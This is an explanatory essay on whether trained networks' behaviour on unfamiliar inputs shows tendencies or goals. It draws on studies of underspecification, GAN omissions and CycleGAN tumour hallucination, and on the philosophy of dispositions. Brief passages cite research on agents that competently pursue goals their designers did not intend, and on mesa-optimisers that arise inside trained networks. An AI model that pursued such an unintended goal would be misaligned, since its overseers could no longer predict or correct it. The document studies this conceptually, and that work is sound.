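# Whether behaviour on unfamiliar inputs shows that a learned system has goals or tendencies

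## What training fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose only the general form of the rule that turns inputs into outputs, called the architecture. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs on a collection of examples are right or nearly right. Once in use, the network also produces outputs for inputs unlike any of those examples. People often describe these outputs in terms of purpose, saying that the system "wants" something or is "trying" to get somewhere its makers did not intend. Such behaviour might show that the system has a goal, or only a tendency, or neither. Judging which requires knowing what training determines about a network's behaviour and what it leaves undetermined.

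### Loss, reward and policy

In the simplest kind of training, each example pairs an input with a correct answer, say a photograph with the word "fork". The training program runs the network on the input and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. With squared loss, an output of 0.7 where the answer is 1 costs 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves each weight a little that way, and repeats. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, write the aim in the standard way: find the weights θ that minimise

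(1/N) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f_θ is the network, L is the loss and the sum runs over the N training examples. Every term in that sum belongs to a training example. No term refers to any other input.

Game-playing programs and robots usually have no list of correct answers to learn from. Instead, the system, here called an agent, observes its situation and acts, and the training program scores the result with a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the trained rule that maps its observations to its actions. Training changes the weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The reward is part of the training set-up, so engineers can switch it off afterwards and the policy will run as before. Large language models usually go through both kinds of training, first on predicting text and then on rewards that reflect human judgements of their answers.

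### What makes an input unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range of inputs a system trained on, together with their frequencies. Developers normally test a network on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution but are not used in training. A good score on these examples is real but limited evidence. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a contract that covers average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs, which are of a kind that the training distribution contained rarely or never.

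Inputs can be unfamiliar to different degrees and in different ways. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a hypothetical network that learns to recognise forks from pictures of three-tined and five-tined ones. A four-tined fork is new, but it lies between familiar cases. A six-tined fork has more tines than any in the training pictures, but its material, shape and lighting are ordinary. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several ways at once. All of these can count as "out of distribution", but there is no reason to expect a network to handle them equally well.

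### Two rules that agree in training

A training set might have three examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and each correct output equal to its input. The rules y = x and y = x³ both fit these examples perfectly, because each of the three numbers equals its own cube. At x = 2, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 8.

More training on the same inputs will not distinguish the two rules. Both already have zero loss, and a million more copies of the three examples would not change that. Both would also score perfectly on a held-out test drawn from the same three inputs. The rule y = x + c(x³ − x) fits the training set for any number c, because x³ − x is zero at all three points. At x = 2 it gives 2 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c. The two original rules also disagree between the training points, giving 0.5 and 0.125 at x = 0.5. One more example there, or at x = 2, would decide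 between x and x³, but infinitely many other rules would still fit.

Real training sets are often consistent with more than one rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many networks that score equally well on held-out data. Their first example is a textbook model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how readily the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data therefore determine the difference but not the individual values of β and D. For example, a β of 0.3 with a D of 5 days gives the same growth as a β of 0.2 with a D of 10 days. Pairs that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the pair that training produced depended on the fitting procedure's starting value.

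Models trained on the same examples can perform almost identically on familiar inputs and very differently on unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of their training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples similar to the training data. They were then tested on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

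*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer parallel to the x and x³ case. The researchers trained 270 small networks to sort strings of brackets into valid and invalid. Under one rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets; under another, the brackets must also nest properly. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly, because every training string satisfied both or neither. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. But on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, the networks fell into groups, some following the counting rule and some the nesting rule.

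A small third group of networks judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, which they classified correctly, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid strings in the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training and is suppressed on familiar inputs but active on unfamiliar ones. If they are right, one cannot assume that a network handles unfamiliar inputs by the same rule it uses on familiar ones.

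Misleading data explains some of these failures, but not all of them. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did help to predict cancer in those photographs, so training pushed the network towards using it. But if misleading data were the whole explanation, networks with the same training should fail in the same way, and the 100 copies of BERT did not all fail in the same way.

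### Inductive bias

The training data leave open many ways to behave on unfamiliar inputs, but the architecture and training method favour some over others. This is called inductive bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) defines it as the assumptions by which a learning algorithm generalises beyond its training data. These assumptions need not have been written down, and most are side effects of engineering choices.

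The x and x³ example has a definite answer once the network is specified. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Each unit's graph is a straight line with one kink, so adding up many of them gives a chain of straight segments that stays straight beyond the last kink. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice the graph becomes straight almost immediately outside the training range. They also proved that an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, computes a linear function everywhere if the labels fit that function and the training inputs include a full set of perpendicular directions together with their opposites. On a number line, 1 and −1 meet the condition on inputs. So this network, trained on the three examples,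 will output 2 at x = 2, even if the person who made the labels had x³ in mind, because the labels are the same either way.

How a network behaves outside its training range depends partly on the type of unit it uses. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks with different units on the same data, y = x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. Beyond it, a ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge, about 6, which would put it near 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The network with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both extremes, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network with GELU units, which are common in language models, grew in a straight line on both sides.

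Networks with large inputs, such as images, often behave differently. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text. As they tested the networks on inputs less and less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. For a network trained on ten kinds of object in equal numbers, that means a probability of about one tenth for each. The researchers attribute this to the inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so that fixed terms in the network dominate the output. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Rocha and colleagues see no contradiction with the straight-line results, which concern networks with unbounded outputs and no internal rescaling of signals.

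A more general bias runs towards simple rules. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out one mathematical account of it, from a theory of Bayesian statistics. Each candidate solution carries a cost of roughly

n × loss + λ × log n,

where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the solution's complexity; the lower cost wins. Since n grows much faster than log n, a simple and slightly inaccurate solution can win while data are scarce and lose once they are plentiful. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by treating learning as data compression, and report that real networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic test. But when two solutions fit the training distribution equally well, as x and x³ do, the loss terms cancel and only complexity is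 left to decide. More data of the same kind will then never favour the more complex rule.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary training, because the theory describes Bayesian inference and gradient descent may not reach the same solution. Which solution counts as simple also depends on the network. In the bracket experiment, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pushed networks of one and three layers towards counting and networks of two layers towards nesting.

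### A record, a tendency, a goal

One can describe a trained system's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training at three levels, which commit the speaker to very different claims. In an invented example, an agent trains in a hundred straight corridors, each with a lamp at the east end, and gets a reward for reaching the lamp. By the end of training it walks east every time.

The most cautious description is a record of inputs and outputs, such as "the agent went east in these hundred corridors". If the log is accurate, this description is indisputable, but it implies nothing about what the agent would do in any other corridor.

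Saying that the agent tends to walk east in corridors adds a claim of stability. A tendency is a stable disposition to produce a certain kind of output under stated conditions, and it involves no claim about purpose. For example, we can describe the drift towards a constant output by giving the condition (inputs increasingly unlike the training data), the output and even the mechanism, without mentioning what the network is for. Such claims can still have predictive force. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measure a model's systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, which they call propensities. In one of their examples, a system with a bias towards red must pick the fuller of two pots. A slight bias is enough to make it take a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but it takes a much stronger bias to pass up a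 blue pot with $200. An estimate of the bias therefore predicts how the system will choose between pots it has not yet seen. In their experiments with language models, estimates from one set of tasks did predict behaviour on others.

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, with the behaviour changing as needed to do so. Accounts differ on what this requires. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a demanding account, in which a policy plans towards goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest illustration is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible sequences of actions, uses a learned model of its surroundings to predict where each would lead, and scores the results with a learned reward model. If the reward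 model has learned to score some outcome in the world highly, that outcome is a goal in their sense.

The descriptions of the agent in the corridor predict different behaviour as soon as the corridor changes. The record is not in the table because it makes no prediction for any row.

| New situation | Tendency to walk east | Goal of reaching the lamp | Goal of reaching the east end |
|---|---|---|---|
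| Another ordinary corridor | Walks east | Walks east | Walks east |
| Lamp moved to the west end | Walks east | Walks west | Walks east |
| Wall across the corridor, with a way round that starts to the west | Walks east into the wall | Takes the way round | Takes the way round |

Moving the lamp tells a goal of reaching the lamp apart from the other two descriptions, but it cannot tell a goal of reaching the east end from a mere habit of walking east. A well-known game-playing agent, which ran on to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin it was trained to collect, leaves an observer with the same ambiguity. It takes an obstacle to separate the goal from the habit. Even then the evidence needs care, because an agent with a goal may lack the skill to find the way round, and a sufficiently elaborate set of habits could reproduce the detour. (Philosophers press a more general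 worry, that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many different goals.)

Whether a system is described as having a tendency or a goal matters because people act on the description. If an image generator merely tends to leave people out of its pictures, one should expect only more pictures without people under the same conditions. If it had the goal of removing people, one should expect it to find another means when the usual one failed. The remedies differ too. Ngo and colleagues distinguish a policy that acts incompetently on unfamiliar inputs from one that competently advances a goal its designers did not intend. Giving a planning agent a better model of its surroundings would help with the incompetence, but could make it pursue a wrong goal more effectively. Similarly, a single wall will keep the corridor agent away from the east end if it only has a tendency to walk east, but if its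 goal is to get there, people will need to close off every route it can find.

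## Image models that leave out what they cannot represent, and what a tendency is

Some image generators leave people out of their pictures. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a network trained on photographs of churches to reproduce real photographs, and it produced plausible scenes without the people. On their web page for the study, they describe the network as seeming to "avoid drawing people". The similar claim that the network "removes" people could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

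### Ignoring, omitting and removing

A system ignores a feature when its output doesn't depend on that feature. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object has to pick one of the ten even when the photograph shows something else, so its output can't indicate that the object is of an unknown kind. Kang and colleagues added an eleventh option, to give no answer, which scored 0 points, compared with 1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one. Abstaining had never been the right answer for any training image, and a standard classifier went on naming a class practically every time as they added noise to the photographs.

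A system omits a feature when its output lacks the feature but should have it. This requires a standard of comparison, such as a photograph the output should match or a population of images it should resemble.

A system removes a feature from the world when it acts so that the feature is no longer there, as a sorting robot would if it pushed every unfamiliar object off its conveyor belt. The image models only left features out of the images they produced, so a tumour missing from a scan was still in the patient's head.

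A feature's absence from a picture also does not prove that the network ignored it. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues describe an example from CycleGAN, which trains one network to translate images from one type to another and a second network to translate them back. When CycleGAN turns a map into a satellite photograph, the place names are no longer visible, since they have no counterpart in such photographs. The second network can still restore the correct names, because the first has encoded them in the photograph in patterns too faint to notice. Adding a little random noise to each pixel usually destroys the code.

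### People missing from churches and bedrooms

Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images, and training rewards it for telling them apart. Training rewards the generator for producing images that the discriminator classes as real.

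Bau and colleagues first compared whole populations of images. They ran 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real photographs through a program that assigns every pixel to one of 336 classes, such as "person" or "curtain", and compared the area that each class covered. The church generator produced too few pixels of people, cars, palm trees and signboards, and too many of earth, rivers and rock. The researchers also reduced each comparison to a single distance,

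‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½),

where μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts per class in the generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t record how those counts vary together. The distance is zero when the averages and the variation are the same in both sets. For three generators trained on the same bedroom photographs, it came to 428.4 (WGAN-GP), 85.2 (Progressive GAN) and 22.6 (StyleGAN). Two random samples of real bedroom photographs were 5.57 apart, so sampling error alone does not explain even the best generator's score. StyleGAN drew about the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion, but still too few doors, wardrobes and people.

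Pixel counts don't show what went wrong in a particular picture. The generator might have drawn people so badly that the labelling program did not recognise them. To find out, the researchers took real photographs with people in them and looked for the closest image that the generator could make. The generator takes random numbers as input, not photographs, so a separate program searched by adjusting values inside the generator until its output was as close as possible to the photograph. Searching through the whole generator failed because it had too many layers, so the researchers searched only over inputs to the later layers. The later layers can make any image that the whole generator can, so if they cannot produce a person, neither can the whole generator.

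The omissions could have come from the search rather than the generator. As a control, the researchers ran the search on images the generator had made, for which a perfect match must exist. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* reports an accuracy above 99% on these images. With real photographs, large human figures were missing from the result. The generator usually left objects out entirely rather than blurring or distorting them, and the rest of the scene looked as if they had never been there. In one exception, a picture of newlyweds kissing on church steps came back without the couple but with a wedding-dress texture on the cathedral door.

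The photographs on the project page came from the training set, so the generators left out people even when the input was familiar. They had failed to learn part of their training distribution, a fault known as mode dropping. When the researchers tried unfamiliar photographs, the generators also made substitutions. For example, the bedroom generator's closest match to a dining table with a white tablecloth looked like a bed with a white sheet.

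MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* reports the researchers' suspicion that "machine laziness" could explain the omissions, in that a GAN may learn that it is easier to concentrate on buildings and landscapes than on people and cars. The phrase is misleading if taken literally, because a generator does the same calculations for a crowd as for an empty square, so leaving people out saves no computation. It is more reasonable as a guess about training, but it is not a finding. The researchers ask why a generator should ignore people when they are more frequent in the training photographs than some other classes, such as fountains, and they leave the question open.

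The models may leave people out because a malformed figure shows that an image is fake, while a church with nobody in front of it looks like an ordinary photograph. Training would then have discouraged bad drawings of people without doing much to encourage good ones. The experiments do not test this explanation.

### How a feature can vanish by default

A feature can also disappear without any pressure against it. Suppose a system handles objects described by three numbers, but the third number was zero in every training example, and the system can only produce outputs of the form (a, b, 0). Given the object (3, 2, 5), it returns the closest output it can make. The squared distance to be minimised is

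(3 − a)² + (2 − b)² + 5².

The first two terms are zero when a = 3 and b = 2, and the third does not depend on a or b. The output is therefore (3, 2, 0). The system has learned only two of the three dimensions, so the output lacks the third feature, even though nothing in the calculation favoured leaving it out.

Gradient descent can produce a system like this without anyone intending it. The correction to a weight depends on its input, so if the third input is zero in every training example, its weight never receives a correction. If that weight started at zero, or if weight decay has pushed it there, the trained system passes on no information about the third feature.

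Now suppose the third number had been 4 in every training example, so the system can only produce outputs of the form (a, b, 4). It will turn (3, 2, 5) into (3, 2, 4). The third place is no longer empty, but its content comes from the training data, not the object. The system falls back on whatever was usual in training, which was zero in the first version, so it would be wrong to say that it tends towards absence. Similarly, where the generator cannot make a person, the search for the nearest church image finds one with wall or bushes there.

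Something similar caused the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed. Each layer of a network passes on signals strongly in some directions and weakly in others. For familiar images, most of the signal lay in the directions that the next layer passed on strongly. As the researchers rotated the images or added noise, more of the signal fell outside those directions and was lost, like the 5 in third place, so the output depended mainly on the network's fixed terms.

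This drift can look like caution. In the task with the eleventh option, Kang and colleagues trained another network to predict how many points each answer would earn. Naming any particular one of the ten classes earned on average

1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × (−4) = −3.5

points over the training data, and abstaining earned 0. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions drifted towards these averages, so abstaining had the highest predicted score more and more often. An observer might well call the network careful. But if wrong answers had cost nothing, the average for naming a class would have been 0.1, and the same drift would have led it to guess every time. The caution comes from the scoring that the researchers chose.

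Rocha and colleagues consider drift towards a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than a wildly wrong output, because people are less likely to suspect it. The same could be true of a picture of an empty church square, which also looks plausible.

### Tumours added and removed to match a population

In an earlier medical study, training did reward the absence of a feature. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to translate brain scans from one type, called Flair, to another, called T1. They started with 1,700 image slices from a synthetic dataset, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour scans in the T1 training data across eleven levels, from 0% to 100%, and trained a network with each of three losses at every level, for a total of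 33 networks.

The simplest loss, L1, used pairs of scans of the same slice and measured how far each translated pixel was from the corresponding pixel in the real T1 scan. CycleGAN used no pairs. Its discriminator D learned to separate real T1 scans b from translations f(a) by maximising

E[log D(b)] + E[log(1 − D(f(a)))],

where E stands for an average over scans, and the translator learned to make D(f(a)) large. A further term penalised translations from which a second network could not recover the original. None of these terms compares a translation with the true T1 scan of the same brain. If the real T1 scans in training are all healthy, a tumour in a translation marks it as a fake, and the translator can lower its loss by getting rid of the tumour. The third loss, a conditional GAN, also had a discriminator, but one that judged each translation together with its source scan, using paired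 data.

All the networks then translated the same 300 test scans, of which 53% had tumours. A separate classifier, accurate on 80% of the test set, stood in for a doctor in judging which translations showed tumours. With CycleGAN, the share classed as having tumours rose over the eleven steps as the share of tumours in the T1 training data rose. The network trained on healthy T1 scans erased tumours, and the one trained only on tumour scans added them to healthy brains. The classifier's results for the conditional GAN were steadier, but that network's pixel error varied with the training mixture. L1 was the least affected and failed mainly at 0%, when it had to translate tumours without having trained on any.

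That failure resembles the (3, 2, 0) case. The study therefore contains two ways for a tumour to disappear, and varying the mixture helps to distinguish them. If a network cannot represent tumours, the problem should ease once tumours appear in its training data, and it should not create tumours where there were none. The L1 networks fit this description. Even the one trained only on tumour scans could translate healthy brains, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the healthy tissue in every tumour scan. If the loss rewards matching a population, tumours should become gradually more or less common as the mixture changes, and new ones should appear in healthy brains, as happened with CycleGAN. The classifier was imperfect and there was only one network for each loss and mixture, so chance differences between training runs could explain an odd result at one step, but probably not a rise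 across all eleven.

Wu and colleagues later adapted the experiment to a newer dataset. All their source scans were healthy, 60% of the target scans had tumours, and the 335 test scans were all of healthy brains, so any tumour in the output was false. An automatic tumour detector gave CycleGAN an instance-level false-positive rate of 22.7%, and four other methods scored between 21.8% and 41.2%. The researchers' own method gives the network a separate route for information with no counterpart in the other type of image, which reduced the rate to 4.2%. They found a similar effect when translating aerial photographs into maps. As the share of training maps with highways rose from 0% to 65%, every method but theirs drew more highways that did not exist.

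### Newer restoration and editing models

The technology in the church and tumour studies is now outdated. Most image restoration today uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, tested 20 models, 13 of them diffusion models, on 354 damaged images, and 56 human evaluators scored the 7,080 results. Images with small faces, crowds, hands, feet or text were still among the worst, while animal fur and cartoons generally came out well.

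But where the church generator had left people out altogether, the newer models typically produced distorted faces and malformed hands. The evaluators also rated detail from −3 (far too little) to +3 (far too much). Most results had too little, with scores concentrated between −2 and −1. The GANs and the older non-generative models never produced too much detail, whereas the diffusion models and general-purpose image generators sometimes did. These results count against treating omission as something that image models do in general. They do not prove that newer generators have stopped omitting people, because restoring a damaged photograph is a different task from generating one from random numbers.

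In some cases the measurement, rather than the network, causes a missing or invented detail. Suppose three numbers describe each object, but a scanner records only the first two. It then records (3, 2) for both (3, 2, 5) and (3, 2, 0). Any reconstruction method must give the same answer for both objects, so its third number will be wrong by at least 2.5 for one of them. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove general results of this kind. For methods whose outputs are realistic and consistent with the measurement, they show that the size of false details is limited to roughly the greatest distance between two realistic images that the measurement cannot distinguish. They also prove that some false details below this limit are unavoidable for any method that responds too little to changes in the measurement, or that returns too narrow a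 range of answers consistent with it.

Images can be rated well overall and still contain such errors. Iagaru and colleagues cite an evaluation of accelerated MRI with AI reconstruction in which 94.5% of the scan sequences had good or fair image quality, but 84.8% contained newly introduced artefacts.

How often a model is reported to omit things also depends on what researchers count. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) uses "hallucination" for removed features as well as added ones, and shows a scan in which the reconstruction erased the evidence of a torn knee cartilage. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the reconstruction must have introduced or amplified meaningful content, and missing texture does not necessarily qualify.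 *VHA* (2026) describes a way to measure additions and omissions together. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, writes one set of questions from the original image and another from the enhanced version, then answers both sets for each image. The questions from the original reveal what is missing or changed, and those from the enhanced version reveal what was added.

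Image-editing models can make changes nobody asked for. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, one in which the edit also beautified a person and another in which it moved an elephant.

### What a tendency claim has to state

A claim that a system has a tendency should specify four things: what has the tendency (the bearer), what sets it off (the trigger), the range of conditions in which it holds, and how often the response occurs compared with a baseline. "AI removes tumours from scans" specifies none of them. A better claim would be that a CycleGAN translator trained on tumour-free T1 scans (bearer), given a Flair scan with a tumour (trigger) from the same kind of dataset (conditions), leaves out the tumour more often than a translator trained on a balanced mixture (rate and baseline).

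Philosophers have long discussed such claims as claims about dispositions. On the simplest account, a thing is disposed to respond to a trigger when it would respond if the trigger occurred. C. B. Martin's "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994) argues against this account with the example of an electrical wire. A live wire is disposed to pass current to a conductor that touches it. Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", that detects this contact and instantly makes a dead wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the dead wire, so the simple account counts the wire as live, even though it is dead until something touches it. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. Dispositions that come or go in response to their own trigger are called finkish.

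David Lewis replied in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997) that the thing must also keep, for long enough, the internal property that would cause the response. This deals with the electro-fink but not with masks, which block the response without changing the internal property. For example, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it will not break when dropped. There are also mimics, which produce the response without the disposition. Mark Johnston's example is a sturdy gold chalice that an angel has resolved to shatter if anyone drops it.

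All three complications can arise with image models. Suppose an engineer adds a filter to the church generator that compares each reconstruction with the original photograph and pastes any missing people back in. The filter masks the generator's tendency to leave people out. The generator still has that tendency, and the omissions will return if the filter fails, but the combined system no longer has it. Whether the problem is fixed therefore depends on whether we are judging the generator or the whole product. A user may care only about the product, but an engineer who wants to reuse the generator elsewhere needs to test it without the filter.

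A privacy tool that painted over the people in a competent generator's pictures would mimic a tendency to omit them. The output might look just like that of Bau and colleagues' church model, but the generator would have no such tendency. Measurement errors can mislead in the same way, for instance if the labelling program overlooks people who are in the picture. The reconstructions helped to rule this out, because the figures were visibly missing.

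Finkish cases require something to change in response to the test. An ordinary trained network does not change, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. A service that detected people in an uploaded photograph and switched to a better model would be finkish if we treat the service as the thing that has the tendency. So would a system that kept learning from each photograph before producing its output. Bau and colleagues' search raises a similar problem, because it adjusts values inside the generator for each photograph and may reach images that the unaltered generator could not make. But this would make the generator look more capable than it is, so the objects still missing after the search are good evidence of omission.

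The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman also used a rate in "On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals" (2008). They proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the trigger occurs. This suits trained networks, which seldom respond the same way every time. But the rate depends on which cases are counted, as one of Kang and colleagues' exceptions shows. They trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, and its outputs drifted towards the usual constant as they blurred the pictures. When they added random specks instead, the outputs moved further from the constant and the estimated ages rose. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurred and speckled faces are both unfamiliar, so "on unfamiliar inputs" is too broad a description of when the outputs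 drift towards the constant.

### Which image cases earn the word

| Case | Bearer and trigger | Baseline | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | GANs trained on churches or bedrooms, given random numbers | Real photographs of the same scenes | A tendency to draw too few people |
| Cohen and colleagues | CycleGAN translators, given brain scans | The same scans under other training mixtures | A tendency to shift scans towards the training mixture |
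| Kang and colleagues | Networks for images and text, given increasingly unfamiliar inputs | Their outputs on familiar inputs | A tendency to drift towards a constant, with known exceptions |
| He and colleagues | An editing model, given an instruction | None | A record of two unwanted changes |

The evidence for a tendency is strongest for the CycleGAN translators, because changing the suspected cause, the mix of healthy and diseased scans in training, changed the behaviour in both directions. "A tendency to remove tumours" is the wrong description, because it fits the networks trained on mostly healthy scans but not those trained on mostly diseased ones. The result also does not establish that a trained translator has the goal of matching a population, even though training rewarded it for doing so. It processes one scan at a time and keeps no count of the tumours it has already produced,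 so it could not make up for a run of healthy scans by adding tumours to later ones.

Bau and colleagues' results also show a tendency, but only for the generators they studied and under the conditions they tested. The two unwanted edits do not establish one, because the researchers picked them to illustrate a problem that their method addresses. Establishing a rate would require many edits and a baseline, such as how often the same model alters a face when the instruction asks for no change.

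## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Researchers can show that an image generator tends to leave people out of its pictures without asking what it is trying to achieve. Saying that a system has a goal is a stronger claim, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would make it true. On an interpretive account, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. On a representational account, something inside the system must stand for the outcome and help select the actions that lead to it. On a counterfactual account, the system would have to act differently if its actions had different effects. All three accounts imply that a person walking to a shop to buy milk has a goal, but they often differ on thermostats, insects and trained networks.

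### Goals that make behaviour predictable

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. With the physical stance, one works from its physical composition and the laws of physics. With the design stance, one assumes it will do what its designers intended, which is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

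The intentional stance is often the only practical one. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot trace its electrical currents to predict its next move, but can assume that it wants to win. Dennett estimates that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the assumption rules out most of the others.

His account of belief and desire rests on three premises:

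1. The intentional stance reliably predicts the behaviour of some systems in many different situations.
2. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works for a given system is an objective fact.
3. There is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being a system for which it works.

It follows that a system has a goal if that goal is part of the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour.

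The third premise is the controversial one. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone. If they have no use for the intentional stance, it might seem that we have beliefs and desires only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they saw him as placing an order, they would not realise that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have affected the market in the same way.

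The objection that everything has a goal on this account is harder to answer. Dennett raises it himself, using the example of a lectern. We can say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, and the lectern does. Any behaviour can be explained in a similar way. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible course of events a score. Whatever a system does, some utility function scores exactly that behaviour 1 and everything else 0, and the system maximises it perfectly. If that were enough for having a goal, we would learn nothing about a trained network from being told that it has one.

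Dennett answers that attributing a goal to the lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to match. The utility function built to fit a system's behaviour has the same fault. We would have to know what the system will do tomorrow before we could write down a function that fits tomorrow's behaviour.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. His examples are pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which take 900 bits to send dot by dot. Suppose a picture shows regular black and white bars, but nine dots are the wrong colour. One can send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the list takes 90 bits and the whole message is much shorter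 than 900 bits. With 90 exceptions, the list alone would take 900 bits, so the message would be no shorter than sending every dot. In the same way, a goal can be a good description of imperfect behaviour if there are not too many exceptions. The made-to-measure utility function is no shorter than a complete listing, because it has to list everything the system does.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter rule, called the unity condition: we may explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett, a philosopher, imagines a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover every case, so we learn nothing more by saying that the animal wants food. Saying so would add something if many kinds of stimulus led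 to many kinds of movement, and these episodes had in common only that the movement was likely to bring the animal food.

### Goals inside the system

Dennett's account does not require a goal to correspond to any particular mechanism. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, do require one, because an object can reliably bring about an outcome without aiming at it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for something that would, but the cap does no searching. They conclude that whether a system pursues a goal depends on the process that produces its behaviour. By their definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents.

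Training procedures are optimisers in this sense, since they search for weights that score well, but the networks they produce usually are not. An image classifier makes few errors because training selected weights that make few errors, not because the classifier looks for ways to reduce them. But training could also produce a network that runs a search of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. They compare this to evolution, which produced plants that follow inherited rules of thumb, but also human brains that can plan. Planning let people do things that were new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers.

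This definition may exclude too much. In an earlier forum post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that many people are goal-directed even though their brains contain no fixed goal that they use to choose actions. He also thinks search is not sufficient. A program that searched for actions whose names begin with the letter A would have an explicit criterion, but hardly a goal. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

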